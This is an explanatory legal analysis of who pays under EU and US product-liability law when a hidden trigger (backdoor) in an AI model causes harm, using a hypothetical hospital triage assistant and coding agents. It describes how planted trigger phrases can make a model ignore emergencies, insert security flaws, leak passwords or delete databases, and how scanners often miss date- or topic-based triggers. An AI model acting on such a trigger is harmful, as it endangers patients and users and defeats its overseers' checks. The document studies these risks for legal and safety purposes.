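> Version 4 of this assistant may contain a hidden trigger, which is an input that makes it write harmful code or run harmful commands although it behaves well otherwise. No available method can rule this out. We scanned version 4 with three methods and found no trigger. When an independent team planted triggers in 40 copies of the model, our scans found 18 of the 20 fixed phrases, but only 5 of the 20 triggers based on dates, topics or long tasks. We did not search for triggers in images. We built version 4 on another company's model and have not seen that company's training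 data. With the default settings, the assistant can change code in one project, but it cannot publish that code, read customer data or connect to the internet. Software outside the model enforces these limits, and we tested them against hostile commands. A trigger could still make the assistant insert a security flaw that your reviewers miss. If you remove the limits, it could misuse any access you give it. Our chief risk officer accepted this risk on 1 December 2026 for the default settings only. If we confirm a trigger, we will tell the regulator within 72 hours, whether or not it has caused harm, and at the same time tell you which versions are affected and how to protect yourself. We will update this statement before we change the model, whenever new evidence makes it inaccurate, and at least every six months.

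## Who pays under EU product liability when a hidden trigger causes harm

A hospital that reads such a statement knows it is taking a risk, but its patients never see the statement. If a hidden trigger injures one of them, EU product-liability law normally makes the company that sold the system pay, even if it took every precaution. The company's strongest defence is the development risk defence, which applies when scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. European courts have disagreed about how this defence applies to dangers that are well known in general but undetectable in a particular product, as hidden triggers can be.

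*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) sets the EU's liability rules for products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. The 1985 directive it replaces still governs older products.

### A claim over the triage assistant

Suppose the company first sells the triage assistant in January 2027, built on a downloaded model that contains a trigger phrase. In March 2029, a stranger adds the phrase in tiny print to a template that family doctors use for referral letters. The hospital's software copies each letter into the nurse's notes. A nurse rates a patient with a severe infection as less ill than they are. The assistant would normally have raised the rating, but the phrase makes it agree with the nurse. The patient waits five hours and loses a leg.

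Product liability applies only if the assistant is a product. The 1985 directive doesn't mention software, but the new one, the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), expressly includes it. Its recitals, which explain the purpose of each rule, add that software counts even if customers only reach it over the internet, and that a provider of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. Mere information is not a product. Rimkutė (2025), in *The New EU Product Liability Directive*, notes that the EU court's ruling that incorrect information did not make a newspaper defective still stands. The company could compare its assistant's ratings to such information, but the recitals list AI systems among the software that can cause damage when it runs.

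The patient can sue the company that sells the assistant. The patient can also sue the developer of the downloaded model, as the maker of a component, if the developer supplied the model commercially. If either is based outside the EU, its importer or authorised representative may also be liable. A court can make any one of them pay the full amount, and that company can then try to recover a share from the others. The hospital's contract cannot reduce what the patient receives.

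The hospital isn't liable under the directive unless it built the assistant or substantially changed it. The patient may still have a claim against the hospital under national law for the nurse's mistake.

### Whether the assistant was defective

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that "a person is entitled to expect". The court decides what the public at large is entitled to expect, which may be more or less than people actually expect.

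The company might argue that nobody is entitled to expect a model without triggers, because nobody knows how to guarantee one. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected a similar argument in 1995, in a case described in legalguide.ie's *Product Liability II*. A mineral water bottle had exploded because of a hairline crack, although the factory had inspected it in seven different ways. The court held that consumers expect a bottle to be free of even microscopic damage that could make it explode, whether or not such damage can be detected.

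The company also can't rely on its statement of residual risk to excuse a defect. Under the recitals, warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe, and a manufacturer can't avoid liability by listing every conceivable side effect.

A better argument is that the assistant did nothing harmful, since it only left the nurse's rating unchanged. However, if the whole purpose of a product is to prevent damage, the court has to consider whether it failed to do so. The recitals give the example of a smoke alarm, and an assistant meant to catch nurses' mistakes is much the same.

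A single missed emergency doesn't prove a defect, because no method of triage catches every one. The assistant's test results were compatible with missing up to 1 in 200 emergencies. Evidence of a trigger would make the patient's case much stronger, since the public is surely entitled to expect that a stranger can't switch off a hospital's safety check with a phrase. According to the recitals, a cybersecurity vulnerability can make a product defective.

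### Getting the evidence

The patient has to prove the defect, the injury and the link between them, but the company holds most of the evidence. Under Article 9, a court must order the company to disclose relevant evidence once the patient shows that the claim is plausible. The patient doesn't yet need to know about the trigger. It might be enough to show that the assistant missed several obvious emergencies that month, all involving letters from the same template.

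The patient should ask for the record of that night's ratings, the exact model file and settings, the scan results and the training records. The court has to limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and protect trade secrets. It could let an independent expert run the model on the company's computers, so the company doesn't have to hand over the weights. It can also require the company to present its evidence in a form the patient can understand.

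With the model and the original note, the expert can have the assistant rate the note twice, once as written and once without the phrase. If the rating changes from "can wait" to "immediate", the phrase caused the lower rating. Doctors would then have to say whether treatment five hours earlier would have saved the leg.

If the company no longer has the model, the patient needs help from the rules on proof. Article 10 makes the court presume a defect in any of these situations:

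- The company fails to disclose relevant evidence when ordered to. This may not cover a file it deleted years earlier, because the order reaches only evidence at its disposal.
- The product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of injury. Failing to keep legally required logs counts. The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems don't yet cover an assistant first sold in January 2027, so the patient would probably have to rely on medical device law.
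- An obvious malfunction caused the injury, as when a glass bottle explodes in normal use. A wrong but plausible rating would rarely qualify.

The court must also presume the defect, the causal link or both if the patient shows that they are likely but they would be excessively difficult to prove, for example because of technical complexity. Under the recitals, the patient doesn't have to explain how the AI system works or how that makes the case difficult. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

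Rimkutė argues that these rules make liability stricter than under the 1985 directive, which had already removed the need to prove fault. Companies object that the rules are vague. The European Justice Forum, which represents business interests, has asked the Commission for guidance on how courts should apply the presumptions, according to *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026), a survey by the law firm Faegre Drinker.

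### The stranger who used the phrase

The stranger caused the injury deliberately, but under Article 13 the company's liability isn't reduced when someone else's act also contributed to the harm. The recitals apply this to attackers who exploit a cybersecurity vulnerability, provided the vulnerability made the product less safe than the public is entitled to expect. The nurse's mistake doesn't reduce the patient's compensation either. If the court awards €400,000, the company has to pay all of it, even if it never finds the stranger. It may be able to recover part from the hospital under national law.

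Only the injured person's own fault can reduce the award. The recitals' example is someone who carelessly fails to install an update that would have prevented the damage. Here the hospital installs the updates, so its delay wouldn't reduce the patient's award.

The company may also avoid liability if the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. This exemption doesn't cover a trigger that was in the downloaded model from the start. Nor does it cover a trigger that arrived in one of the company's own updates, because the directive rules out the exemption for defects in software still within the manufacturer's control.

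### Ten years, or sometimes 25

The patient has three years to sue, starting when they know, or should reasonably know, about the injury, the defect and who is responsible. If investigators don't find the trigger until 2033, the three years may not start until then.

A final deadline also falls ten years after the product went on the market, whatever the patient knows. For an assistant sold in January 2027, that is January 2037. The directive extends this to 25 years when a personal injury is slow to appear. A person whose cancer emerges 15 years after a faulty AI system planned their radiotherapy could still sue.

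The extension doesn't apply when the defect is slow to appear. If nobody enters the trigger phrase until March 2037, a patient injured that day has no claim under the directive, because the injury is immediate and the ten years have passed. Only a substantial modification starts a new ten-year period. Retraining the model might qualify if it changed the product's risks in a way the company hadn't foreseen, but an ordinary update wouldn't.

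### What the development risk defence requires

Under Article 11(1)(e), a company isn't liable if it proves that the "objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" did not allow the defect to be discovered. The 1985 directive had a similar defence, and the main ruling on it is the European Court of Justice's *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (1997).

British law asked whether a producer of similar products "might be expected to have discovered the defect". The European Commission argued that a company could meet this test simply by taking its industry's usual precautions, which would turn strict liability into liability for carelessness. The court dismissed the case because the Commission hadn't shown that British courts would apply the law that way. But it set out what a company has to prove:

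- All scientific and technical knowledge counts, including the most advanced, whatever the standard practice in the company's industry.
- The court presumes that the company had this knowledge, so what it actually knew doesn't matter.
- The knowledge must have been accessible when the product went on sale.

The court left the meaning of "accessible" largely to national courts. Its adviser, Advocate General Tesauro, gave the example of a study published in Chinese in a local journal in Manchuria, which a European manufacturer could not reasonably be expected to find. This exception matters less now that researchers post papers online and software can translate them. A later English judge thought the exception better fit unpublished research kept within a company's laboratory. On that view, a rival's secret scanner would not count against the triage company, but Microsoft's published one would.

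Tesauro also thought a single isolated opinion that a product might be dangerous was enough to make the risk foreseeable. The court did not expressly adopt this view.

The defence depends on whether any available method would have found the trigger, regardless of the company's own care. A company can therefore still succeed without ever scanning its model, but the defence fails if a method published in time would have found the trigger, even if the company ran five other scans.

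### The general danger or this trigger

The court did not decide in 1997 exactly what must be undiscoverable. The question came before the High Court in *A and others v National Blood Authority and another* (2001), a claim by 114 people in England and Wales who had caught hepatitis C from blood or blood products since March 1988. Doctors and blood services had known since at least the 1970s that transfusions could spread the infection, and thought that between 1% and 3% of British blood carried it. But for much of the period they couldn't tell which bags were infected.

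*English Hepatitis Litigation*, a report by the law firm CMS, says the blood authorities argued that nobody could expect them to discover the infection until scientists had identified the virus and there was a reliable test with practical systems for using it. They put that date at September 1991. The claimants replied that the authorities had known about the defect all along. The High Court declined to ask the European court which side was right.

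Mr Justice Burton decided for the claimants. He held that once a defect is known to exist, a producer that keeps supplying the product does so at its own risk, even if it can't tell which items are affected. The defence protects producers against unknown dangers, so it can cover a product with an occasional fault only until information about the fault becomes accessible.

Burton also considered what would have happened if he was wrong about the law. He found that the infection in individual donations was discoverable from March 1990, about 18 months before Britain began routine screening. If the defence had depended on whether the virus could be found in each bag, people infected before March 1990 would probably have lost, but those infected later could have won because the authorities' actual practice didn't set the standard.

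An Amsterdam court had reached the opposite result two years earlier, in a case covered by BIICL's *Rb. Amsterdam 3 February 1999, NJ 1999, 621 (HIV-contaminated blood)*. A heart surgery patient received blood from a donor who had caught HIV too recently for any test to detect it. The blood service put the chance of this at one in a million. The court held that the blood was defective because the public was entitled to expect blood free of HIV. The claim still failed on the development risk defence because nobody could have found the virus in that donation, even though the general danger was known.

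The table applies the two approaches to different triggers, assuming the trigger was in the model when it went on sale.

| Trigger | If the general danger must be undiscoverable | If only this trigger must be |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed phrase that a published scanner would have found | Defence fails | Defence fails |
| A year that a tester would have found by trying every likely year | Defence fails | Defence fails |
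| A phrase that no published method would have found | Defence probably fails | Defence may succeed |
| A kind of trigger that nobody had yet described | Defence may succeed | Defence may succeed |

### Which approach fits AI

The wording of Article 11 gives the Dutch approach some support. It allows a separate defence if "the defectiveness that caused the damage" probably did not exist when the product went on sale. That phrase clearly refers to the product that caused the injury, so the company could argue that the development risk defence does too. Burton accepted that a similar argument about the 1985 directive had merit but did not find it decisive.

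The English approach also needs a limit. If the common knowledge that software can contain errors were enough to rule out the defence, it would never apply to software, yet EU lawmakers kept the defence in 2024 when they brought software into the directive.

A sensible limit would be to ask if the danger was known in enough detail for a company to decide whether to sell the product, restrict it or insure against the harm. Hidden triggers meet that standard because, by January 2027, researchers had published ways to plant them in language models, shown that they could survive safety training and explained why tests miss them. The company could have restricted what the assistant could do or bought insurance.

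The company's best reply would be that the blood authorities knew some of their own bags were infected, whereas it had no reason to think its own model had a trigger. Researchers planted most of the known examples. The reply would be stronger for an unusual kind of accidental trigger than for a planted phrase. But there were many warnings, and under Tesauro's view even an isolated one would have been enough.

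The comparison with blood also favours AI companies less than it first appears. A blood service has little time to check each donor's bag, whereas an AI company sells copies of a single model file, which it can examine for months first. A trigger that it still can't find is more like a flaw in the design than a single bad bag.

An injured person therefore has the stronger argument if the trigger was a planted phrase. But the EU court has not decided the point, and an English judgment doesn't bind courts in the EU. A court in the Netherlands could still follow the Amsterdam ruling.

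### Whether the theorems help the company

The company might cite the published proofs that testers can't efficiently find some cryptographic backdoors. If its defence requires that the general danger was undiscoverable, these papers hurt its case, because they are accessible scientific work showing that the danger exists. They also show that the company could not have believed that testing had ruled the danger out.

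If only this trigger has to be undiscoverable, then to rely on the proofs the company would have to prove that its model contained the kind of backdoor they cover. The phrase in the referral letters probably doesn't trigger that kind of backdoor, since the same phrase works in every patient's notes. The company also had the weights and the surrounding code, and the proofs for inspectors with that much access don't cover today's language models.

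A trigger can also be discovered without finding it in the model, for example by filtering the training data or checking who changed the weights. The company doesn't have the developer's training data, but the defence depends on whether existing knowledge made it possible to discover the trigger, and a court might not accept that the developer's secrecy made it undiscoverable.

A more useful experiment is to test the saved model with every scanner that was public when the model went on sale. If one of them finds the phrase, the defence fails on either approach. If none does, the company has evidence for the narrower version, although the patient's expert could still name a method the company left out.

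A written statement of residual risk might prove that a company knew about the danger, as companies may worry. But the court presumes that the company knew whatever information was accessible, so saying nothing about triggers does not put it in a better position to use the defence.

### Discoveries after the sale

Under the 1985 directive, the defence depended only on what was known when the product went on sale. The new defence also depends on what was known while the product was "within the manufacturer's control". A manufacturer that can still supply updates has control, so this period may last for years.

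Suppose nobody could have found the phrase in January 2027, but in June 2028 a university publishes a scanner that would have found it. The patient is injured in March 2029. The company had nine months to scan the assistant again, so the patient can argue that the defect became discoverable while the company still controlled the assistant.

The company could argue that the directive's "or" lets it rely on knowledge either at the time of sale or during the period of control, so proving that the trigger was undiscoverable in January 2027 would be enough. But the recital on this defence mentions only the period of control, and the company's reading would make the addition of that period almost pointless. The directive gives no grace period, so a court would also have to decide how to treat a scanner published the day before an injury.

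A company that sells connected AI products should therefore keep each version it has sold and run important new scanners on it. The directive doesn't require companies to supply updates, but a company that leaves a discoverable trigger in place is unlikely to succeed with the defence.

### A model family under suspicion

In *Boston Scientific*, a 2015 case about pacemakers and implanted defibrillators, the EU court held that a device can be defective because it belongs to a series with a potential defect, even without proof that the device itself has the defect. Rimkutė notes that the court relied on the particularly high level of safety that patients are entitled to expect from such devices. The new directive's recitals keep the rule for a product in "the same production series as a product already proven to be defective".

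This rule adds little for identical copies of an AI model, since a trigger in one copy is in all of them. It matters more for related models. By the time investigators find a trigger in the downloaded model, 50 companies may have fine-tuned it for their own products. A court would then have to decide whether those products belong to one series even though their weights differ. Since a backdoor can survive fine-tuning, there is a good case for treating them as one series, at least until a company shows that its version does not contain that trigger.

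Companies can often check quickly whether a known phrase triggers the model, because anyone with the model can enter the phrase and see what happens. Doctors can't easily examine a pacemaker inside a patient, so a court may be less willing to presume a defect in software than in an implant. If the phrase has no effect, testers should also try partial and altered versions.

The recital's wording requires someone to have already proved that one member of a family is defective, so suspicion about the whole family isn't enough. A report that a developer was careless with its training data, for example, wouldn't meet that requirement.

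A defective product leads to compensation only if a person has suffered damage. In *Boston Scientific*, the court treated the cost of necessary operations to replace patients' devices as compensable damage. A patient whom the triage assistant rated correctly has suffered no damage. The hospital can't recover the cost of replacing the assistant under the directive, because it isn't a natural person and damage to the defective product itself isn't covered. The rule is therefore most useful after an injury, for example when the company has deleted the version that caused it but a sister version still responds to the phrase.

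### Differences between countries

EU countries must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. According to Faegre Drinker, only Hungary had finished by 24 June. Thirteen countries, including France, Spain and Poland, had made no significant public progress, and the firm thought some of them might miss the deadline.

Countries may keep existing rules that exclude the development risk defence if they notify the Commission by the same date. Article 18 also lets them introduce new exclusions for specific categories of product, if these are proportionate and serve the public interest. A country could therefore remove the defence for medical AI alone, but it would have to notify the Commission and wait up to six months for a non-binding opinion.

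Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, compared the countries' choices in June.

| Country | Stage in June 2026 | Development risk defence |
|---|---|---|
| Hungary | Law adopted in December 2025 | Kept, with limits for medicines |
| Germany | Revised bill | Kept, except for genetically engineered products |
| Croatia, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Netherlands, Slovakia, Sweden | Published bills or drafts | Kept |
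| Finland | Published draft | Excluded, as under its earlier law |

The law of the patient's home country usually applies if the product is sold there. A Finnish patient could therefore win even if nobody anywhere could have found the trigger, while a Danish patient with the same injury might lose because of the defence.

Countries also differ on evidence. The Finnish and Swedish drafts let patients use the presumption for complex cases when proof is difficult, even if the difficulty is not "excessive". The Danish draft would let courts order a company to compile new documents from existing information. The Finnish draft would limit courts to ordering existing evidence. Courts could not fine a company for refusing to hand it over, but they could still presume a defect.

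If a country misses the deadline, a patient generally can't rely on the directive against a private company. Courts must interpret the existing national law in line with the directive as far as possible, but they can't rewrite it. France did not implement the 1985 directive until 1998, ten years late.

### Losses the directive doesn't cover

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, some damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data. Many of the likeliest losses from a hidden trigger fall outside it:

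- **Pure financial loss.** If a coding model writes vulnerable code for a bank and criminals empty customers' accounts, neither the bank nor its customers can claim the money under the directive.
- **Business property.** Only natural persons have claims, and the directive excludes property they use exclusively for work. A self-employed designer could claim for a laptop used both for work and at home, but not for lost files used for work, because the rule for data is stricter.
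- **Privacy and discrimination.** A trigger that sends passwords to a stranger leaks data without destroying it. A trigger that makes a recruitment tool reject people from one town may be unlawful, but it isn't damage under this directive.

People and companies with losses the directive doesn't cover have to use contract law, data protection law or national rules on fault. They can't rely on the directive's presumptions, and in February 2025 the EU withdrew a proposed law that would have helped with fault-based AI claims.

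The directive also exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If volunteers released the model behind the triage assistant, the patient can't sue them under the directive, but the company that built the assistant is liable for the whole product, including the volunteers' model.

The exemption for free and open-source software may not apply when a large AI company gives away a model's weights to attract customers to its paid services, because supplying software free of charge can still be a commercial activity. Some open-weight licences also restrict how people may use or change the model, and a model released under such a licence may not count as free and open-source software.

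The exemption matters most when the company that built the product can't pay. The directive doesn't require companies to carry insurance. If a small triage company goes bankrupt after the first few claims and the model's developers are exempt, later patients may receive nothing. EU countries may set up compensation schemes for this situation, but they don't have to.

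## Liability in the United States and proposals to change the rules

American product-liability law, which mostly comes from state courts, recognizes three kinds of product defect, while the EU directive has a single definition. A company can be liable for one of the three kinds even if it was careful. Liability for the other two depends on what the company could have foreseen and done, so the result of a lawsuit over a hidden trigger may depend on how the court classifies it.

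### The three kinds of defect

The *Restatement (Third) of Torts* is a summary of the law published in 1998 by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and academics. It doesn't bind courts, but they have widely adopted its categories, according to CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, a chapter of a law textbook:

- A **manufacturing defect** exists when a product "departs from its intended design", even if the maker took all possible care.
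- A **design defect** exists when a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and leaving it out makes the product not reasonably safe.
- A **warning defect** exists when reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and leaving them out makes the product not reasonably safe.

Suppose the patient who lost a leg after a stranger hid a trigger phrase in a referral letter had been treated in an American hospital. The patient would probably want to prove a manufacturing defect, because the company could then be liable no matter how careful it had been.

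### Is a planted trigger a manufacturing defect?

The patient can argue that the company meant to build an assistant that corrects nurses' mistakes, and that someone else secretly made it do the opposite. A person who poisons training data does much the same thing as a factory worker who causes a manufacturing defect by loosening a bolt.

The company can reply that manufacturing defects usually affect only the occasional unit, such as a single cracked bottle, while every copy of its model is identical to the file it meant to sell. It can add that no one wrote a design specifying what the weights should be, and that if every unwanted answer counted as a departure from the design, every mistake by a language model would be a manufacturing defect.

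However, the Restatement's definition doesn't require the other copies to be sound. If a contaminated ingredient gets into a whole batch of pills, every pill departs from the recipe. The company's last point is harder to answer, because the patient has to identify something specific that departed from the plan. In *Ford v. Ledesma* (2007), a driver had won $215,380 after the rear axle of his new truck came loose. The Texas Supreme Court ordered a new trial because nobody had asked the jury whether the part deviated from Ford's "specifications or planned output".

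The strength of the claim therefore depends on how the trigger got in:

- If an engineer changed a few neurons without approval, the finished file departs from the one the company meant to sell. This is the patient's strongest case.
- If a contractor slipped poisoned examples into a dataset, the dataset departs from what the company ordered, so the case is also strong.
- If an attacker put poisoned pages on the public web and the company collected them, the company trained on the data it had chosen. The patient would have to rely on the behaviour the company intended, which is a weaker argument.
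- If the company's own managers ordered the backdoor, it was part of the intended design. The patient would have to claim a design defect or fraud.

### Is an unintended trigger a design defect?

When a trigger arises by accident, the training may have gone as planned. The patient could still argue that nobody intended the result, but a court is more likely to treat the trigger as a design defect. The patient then normally has to show that a reasonable alternative design was available.

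A plaintiff would find it difficult to prove that a different way of training the model was a safer alternative. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) says the problem is that no specific piece of programming produces a given answer. The article quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wrote in 2025 that developers don't know precisely why their models make the choices they do. An expert could retrain the model and show that the new version ignores the trigger phrase, but couldn't easily show that it had no other trigger.

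It is easier to prove that a developer should have added a safeguard outside the model. Suppose a coding agent deletes a customer's database, and the developer could have required human approval for deletions at a cost of $100,000 a year. If approval would have cut the annual chance of a $50 million loss from 1% to 0.1%, it would have prevented an average of $450,000 in losses a year. The customer doesn't have to explain the trigger, because human approval would have worked whatever caused the deletion.

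The developer could dispute the 1%, since nobody knows how common such triggers are. It could also argue that constant approvals would make the agent much less useful. The alternative design is weakest when advice causes the harm, because no simple control can separate bad advice from good.

Some states also let a claimant argue that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. A model with an accidental trigger would surely fail that test, but Clune (2024) notes in *The Contemporary Case for Consumer Expectations* that about half the states have dropped or restricted it in favour of weighing risks against benefits. California still uses both tests. Under its 1978 decision in *Barker v. Lull*, once the claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks, which would help claimants who can't inspect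 a model's internals.

### When the claimant can't find the trigger

Section 3 of the Restatement lets a court infer a defect from the accident itself, even if the claimant can't identify the defect. The accident must be of a kind that ordinarily results from a product defect, and it must not have resulted solely from causes other than a defect present at the time of sale.

This fits an agent that suddenly sends every password it can find to an unknown address. It fits the triage assistant badly because a single missed emergency proves little, so the patient would again need evidence of the cluster of failures linked to the letter template.

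Some states require more from claimants. In *Ledesma*, the Texas court said a malfunction alone generally doesn't prove a defect, and that a claimant must identify a specific defect and rule out other causes. A patient in Texas may therefore lose if the company has deleted the model, unless the court penalises the company for destroying evidence.

### Dangers that nobody could have known about

Within two years, New Jersey's Supreme Court gave two different answers on whether manufacturers are liable for failing to warn of dangers that nobody could have known about. In *Beshada v. Johns-Manville* (1982), workers with asbestos-related diseases sued manufacturers for failing to warn them. The manufacturers argued that the danger was unknowable when they sold the asbestos. The court rejected that defence, reasoning that manufacturers can spread the cost of injuries through their prices, that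 scientific knowledge depends partly on how much an industry spends on safety research, and that trials about what scientists could once have discovered would be confusing.

*Feldman v. Lederle* (1984) concerned an antibiotic that had discoloured a child's teeth. This time the court held that a manufacturer has to warn only of dangers it knew or should have known about. But it expected manufacturers to have an expert's knowledge and made them prove that information about the danger wasn't reasonably available. The court limited *Beshada* to its own circumstances. The Restatement also limits design and warning claims to foreseeable risks.

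*Beshada*'s point about research applies well to AI, since developers decide how much to spend looking for triggers. But even under *Feldman*, a company selling a language model today would struggle to argue that it couldn't have warned anyone. It may not know the trigger phrase, but it can warn that the model might contain a trigger and recommend limits on how the model is used. The patient would still have to show that the hospital would have acted on the warning.

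Manufacturing defects are different, because under the Restatement the claimant doesn't have to show that the danger was foreseeable. If a court treated the planted phrase as a manufacturing defect, the patient could win even if no scanner could have found it. The EU's development risk defence has no exception for manufacturing defects, so on this point an American claimant could be better off than a European one.

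### Is AI software a product?

American courts haven't settled when product liability law applies to AI. The leading decision is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, brought by a mother whose son died by suicide after conversations with the company's chatbots. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of the case go ahead. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app, such as its lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in it. She also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech.

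Lawyers disagree about how much the ruling matters. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) treats it as confirmation that courts are extending their design-focused approach from social media to AI. Goldman's *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* warns that early victories like this one might give claimants false hope. The case settled before an appeal court could review it (scenarica, *the warning label*), so other courts are free to disagree.

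The next important rulings may come from California. San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) dealt with a request to coordinate a group of lawsuits against OpenAI, twelve in all according to National Law Review. The claimants say ChatGPT reinforced delusions and encouraged suicidal thoughts. OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software-based service" in its court filings. In a separate federal case over a killing, a judge refused to wait for the state courts, according to Courthouse News, but that ruling concerned overlapping lawsuits, not whether ChatGPT is a product.

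Foreseeability is already in dispute. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports OpenAI's argument that it couldn't have known what a user was planning before he carried out a mass shooting. A company sued over a stranger's trigger phrase would probably make a similar argument.

These claimants mostly object to features the companies chose, such as a chatbot's tendency to agree with its users. No ruling in these cases deals with a hidden trigger, which the company didn't choose. Under the approach in *Garcia*, an agent that runs a harmful command should be easier to treat as a defective product than a chatbot that expresses a harmful idea. If a phrase makes a chatbot give dangerous advice, the claimant should challenge the training that made it respond to the phrase, because if the claimant challenges the advice itself, the company can argue that ideas aren't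 products.

Product liability claims cover only harm to people and property. American courts generally leave purely financial losses to contract law, so a bank robbed through vulnerable code would depend mostly on its contract with the developer to recover its losses.

### Proposals for reform

| Proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Effect on hidden triggers |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Introduced in the US Senate in September 2025; not law | Would settle that AI systems are products, and might cover triggers that a careful developer missed |
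| Strict liability and punitive damages for severe risk | Academic proposal | Would make developers pay extra when a small accident reveals a risk of catastrophe |
| Compulsory insurance | Proposal | Would help ensure that victims get paid, and give insurers a reason to check for triggers |
| New EU rules on AI liability | Parliament divided; earlier proposal withdrawn in 2025 | Depends on whether claimants would have to prove fault |

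### The AI LEAD Act

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act to create national liability rules for AI. According to the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, the bill would classify AI systems as products, which would end the argument in *Garcia* over whether they are. The definition of an AI system in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act* is broad enough to include both the triage assistant and a coding agent.

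PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* lists four grounds on which a developer could be liable, and each would apply differently to a trigger:

- **Careless design.** A developer that skipped available scans or gave an agent unnecessary access could be liable. One that took every reasonable precaution would not.
- **Inadequate warnings.** A developer that said nothing about hidden triggers would be exposed, especially if customers could have limited the harm.
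- **Breach of an express warranty.** A developer that promised "no backdoors" could be liable because the promise was false, however careful it had been.
- **A defective and unreasonably dangerous product.** This could cover a trigger that nobody could have found, if courts apply it without asking about care.

The bill would let individuals, state attorneys general and the US attorney general sue within four years, and it could apply to harm that happened before it passed, according to National Law Review. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argues that it and another Hawley bill would set back American AI and the economy. A stronger objection is that the bill could cover past harm, which developers can't go back and take precautions against.

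PolicyRisk still listed the bill as "introduced" in August. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that at the end of September, several senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability for makers and users of advanced models. Criminal liability would probably add little in cases involving hidden triggers, since serious crimes usually require intent, knowledge or recklessness. At the state level, a New Jersey bill would impose strict liability on chatbot providers, according to EPIC's *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots as Products*.

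### Making small accidents expensive

*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by the law professor Gabriel Weil, proposes a more radical change. Weil starts from the fact that a company can't pay for a catastrophe that does more damage than the company is worth.

Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage. The average cost to society is $100 million a year. A developer worth $50 billion can lose no more than that, so its own average cost is only $5 million a year. It has little financial reason to spend more than $5 million a year on prevention.

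Weil would treat the development of advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with explosives, so that a developer would be liable however careful it was. He would also have courts add punitive damages when a smaller accident showed that the model could have caused a catastrophe. In the example, the developer avoids $95 million of expected cost each year. If it has a 1% chance each year of such an accident, punitive damages of $9.5 billion per accident would restore that expected cost, and the developer could afford to pay them.

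If a trigger made an agent wipe one company's servers while the same agent was running at thousands of other companies, ordinary damages would cover the one company's losses. Damages under Weil's proposal would also reflect the harm that could have occurred if someone had used the trigger at every company running the agent.

The main difficulty is calculating the award. A court would have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened, and an estimate ten times too high would make the award about ten times too high. American courts also usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of more than nine times the actual damages would be constitutional. If wiping the servers cost $10 million, an award of $9.5 billion would be 950 times that amount. Weil identifies a real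 gap in the incentives, but courts couldn't apply the idea on this scale without a major change in the law.

### Compulsory insurance

A law could require developers to carry insurance before they release a model. Victims would then be more likely to be paid if the developer went bankrupt. Insurers could charge less to a developer whose scans found most planted triggers or whose agents had limited access. They could also refuse to cover a developer that wouldn't let anyone test its model.

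Insurers normally use past claims to set their prices, but there are almost no past claims for hidden triggers. Many losses could also occur at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies for $10 million each, and each company has a 1% chance of a claim in a year. If the claims are independent, the insurer can expect to pay about $100 million that year. If all 1,000 companies use the same model and someone publishes its trigger, the insurer could owe as much as $10 billion in a day.

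American nuclear law offers a partial solution by requiring operators to buy private insurance and contribute to a shared fund after a serious accident. In return, it caps their liability. Victims of a very large accident would depend on Congress for anything above the cap, as they would under a similar fund for AI. Careful developers might also object to paying for harm caused by a rival's poisoned model.

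The European Parliament recommended compulsory insurance for high-risk AI in 2020, but the European Commission left it out of its 2022 proposal. Some American insurers are moving away from covering AI, and since January 2026 they have been able to use standard wording that excludes generative AI from general business policies. If no insurer sold the required coverage, a legal duty to buy it would in effect ban the AI systems subject to that duty.

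### The dispute in the European Parliament

The European Commission proposed a directive on AI liability in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. On 22 October 2026, members of the European Parliament argued over whether to bring it back. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialists and Greens wanted AI companies to be liable for harm as other manufacturers are. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared a harmful model to an exploding phone charger. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member from the centre-right, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full set of rules.

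The disagreement doesn't follow party lines exactly. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, names Axel Voss, a centre-right German member of the European Parliament, among those who see gaps in the law. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen had said the AI Act was enough to deal with the risks of autonomous agents. By late October the Commission hadn't made a new proposal.

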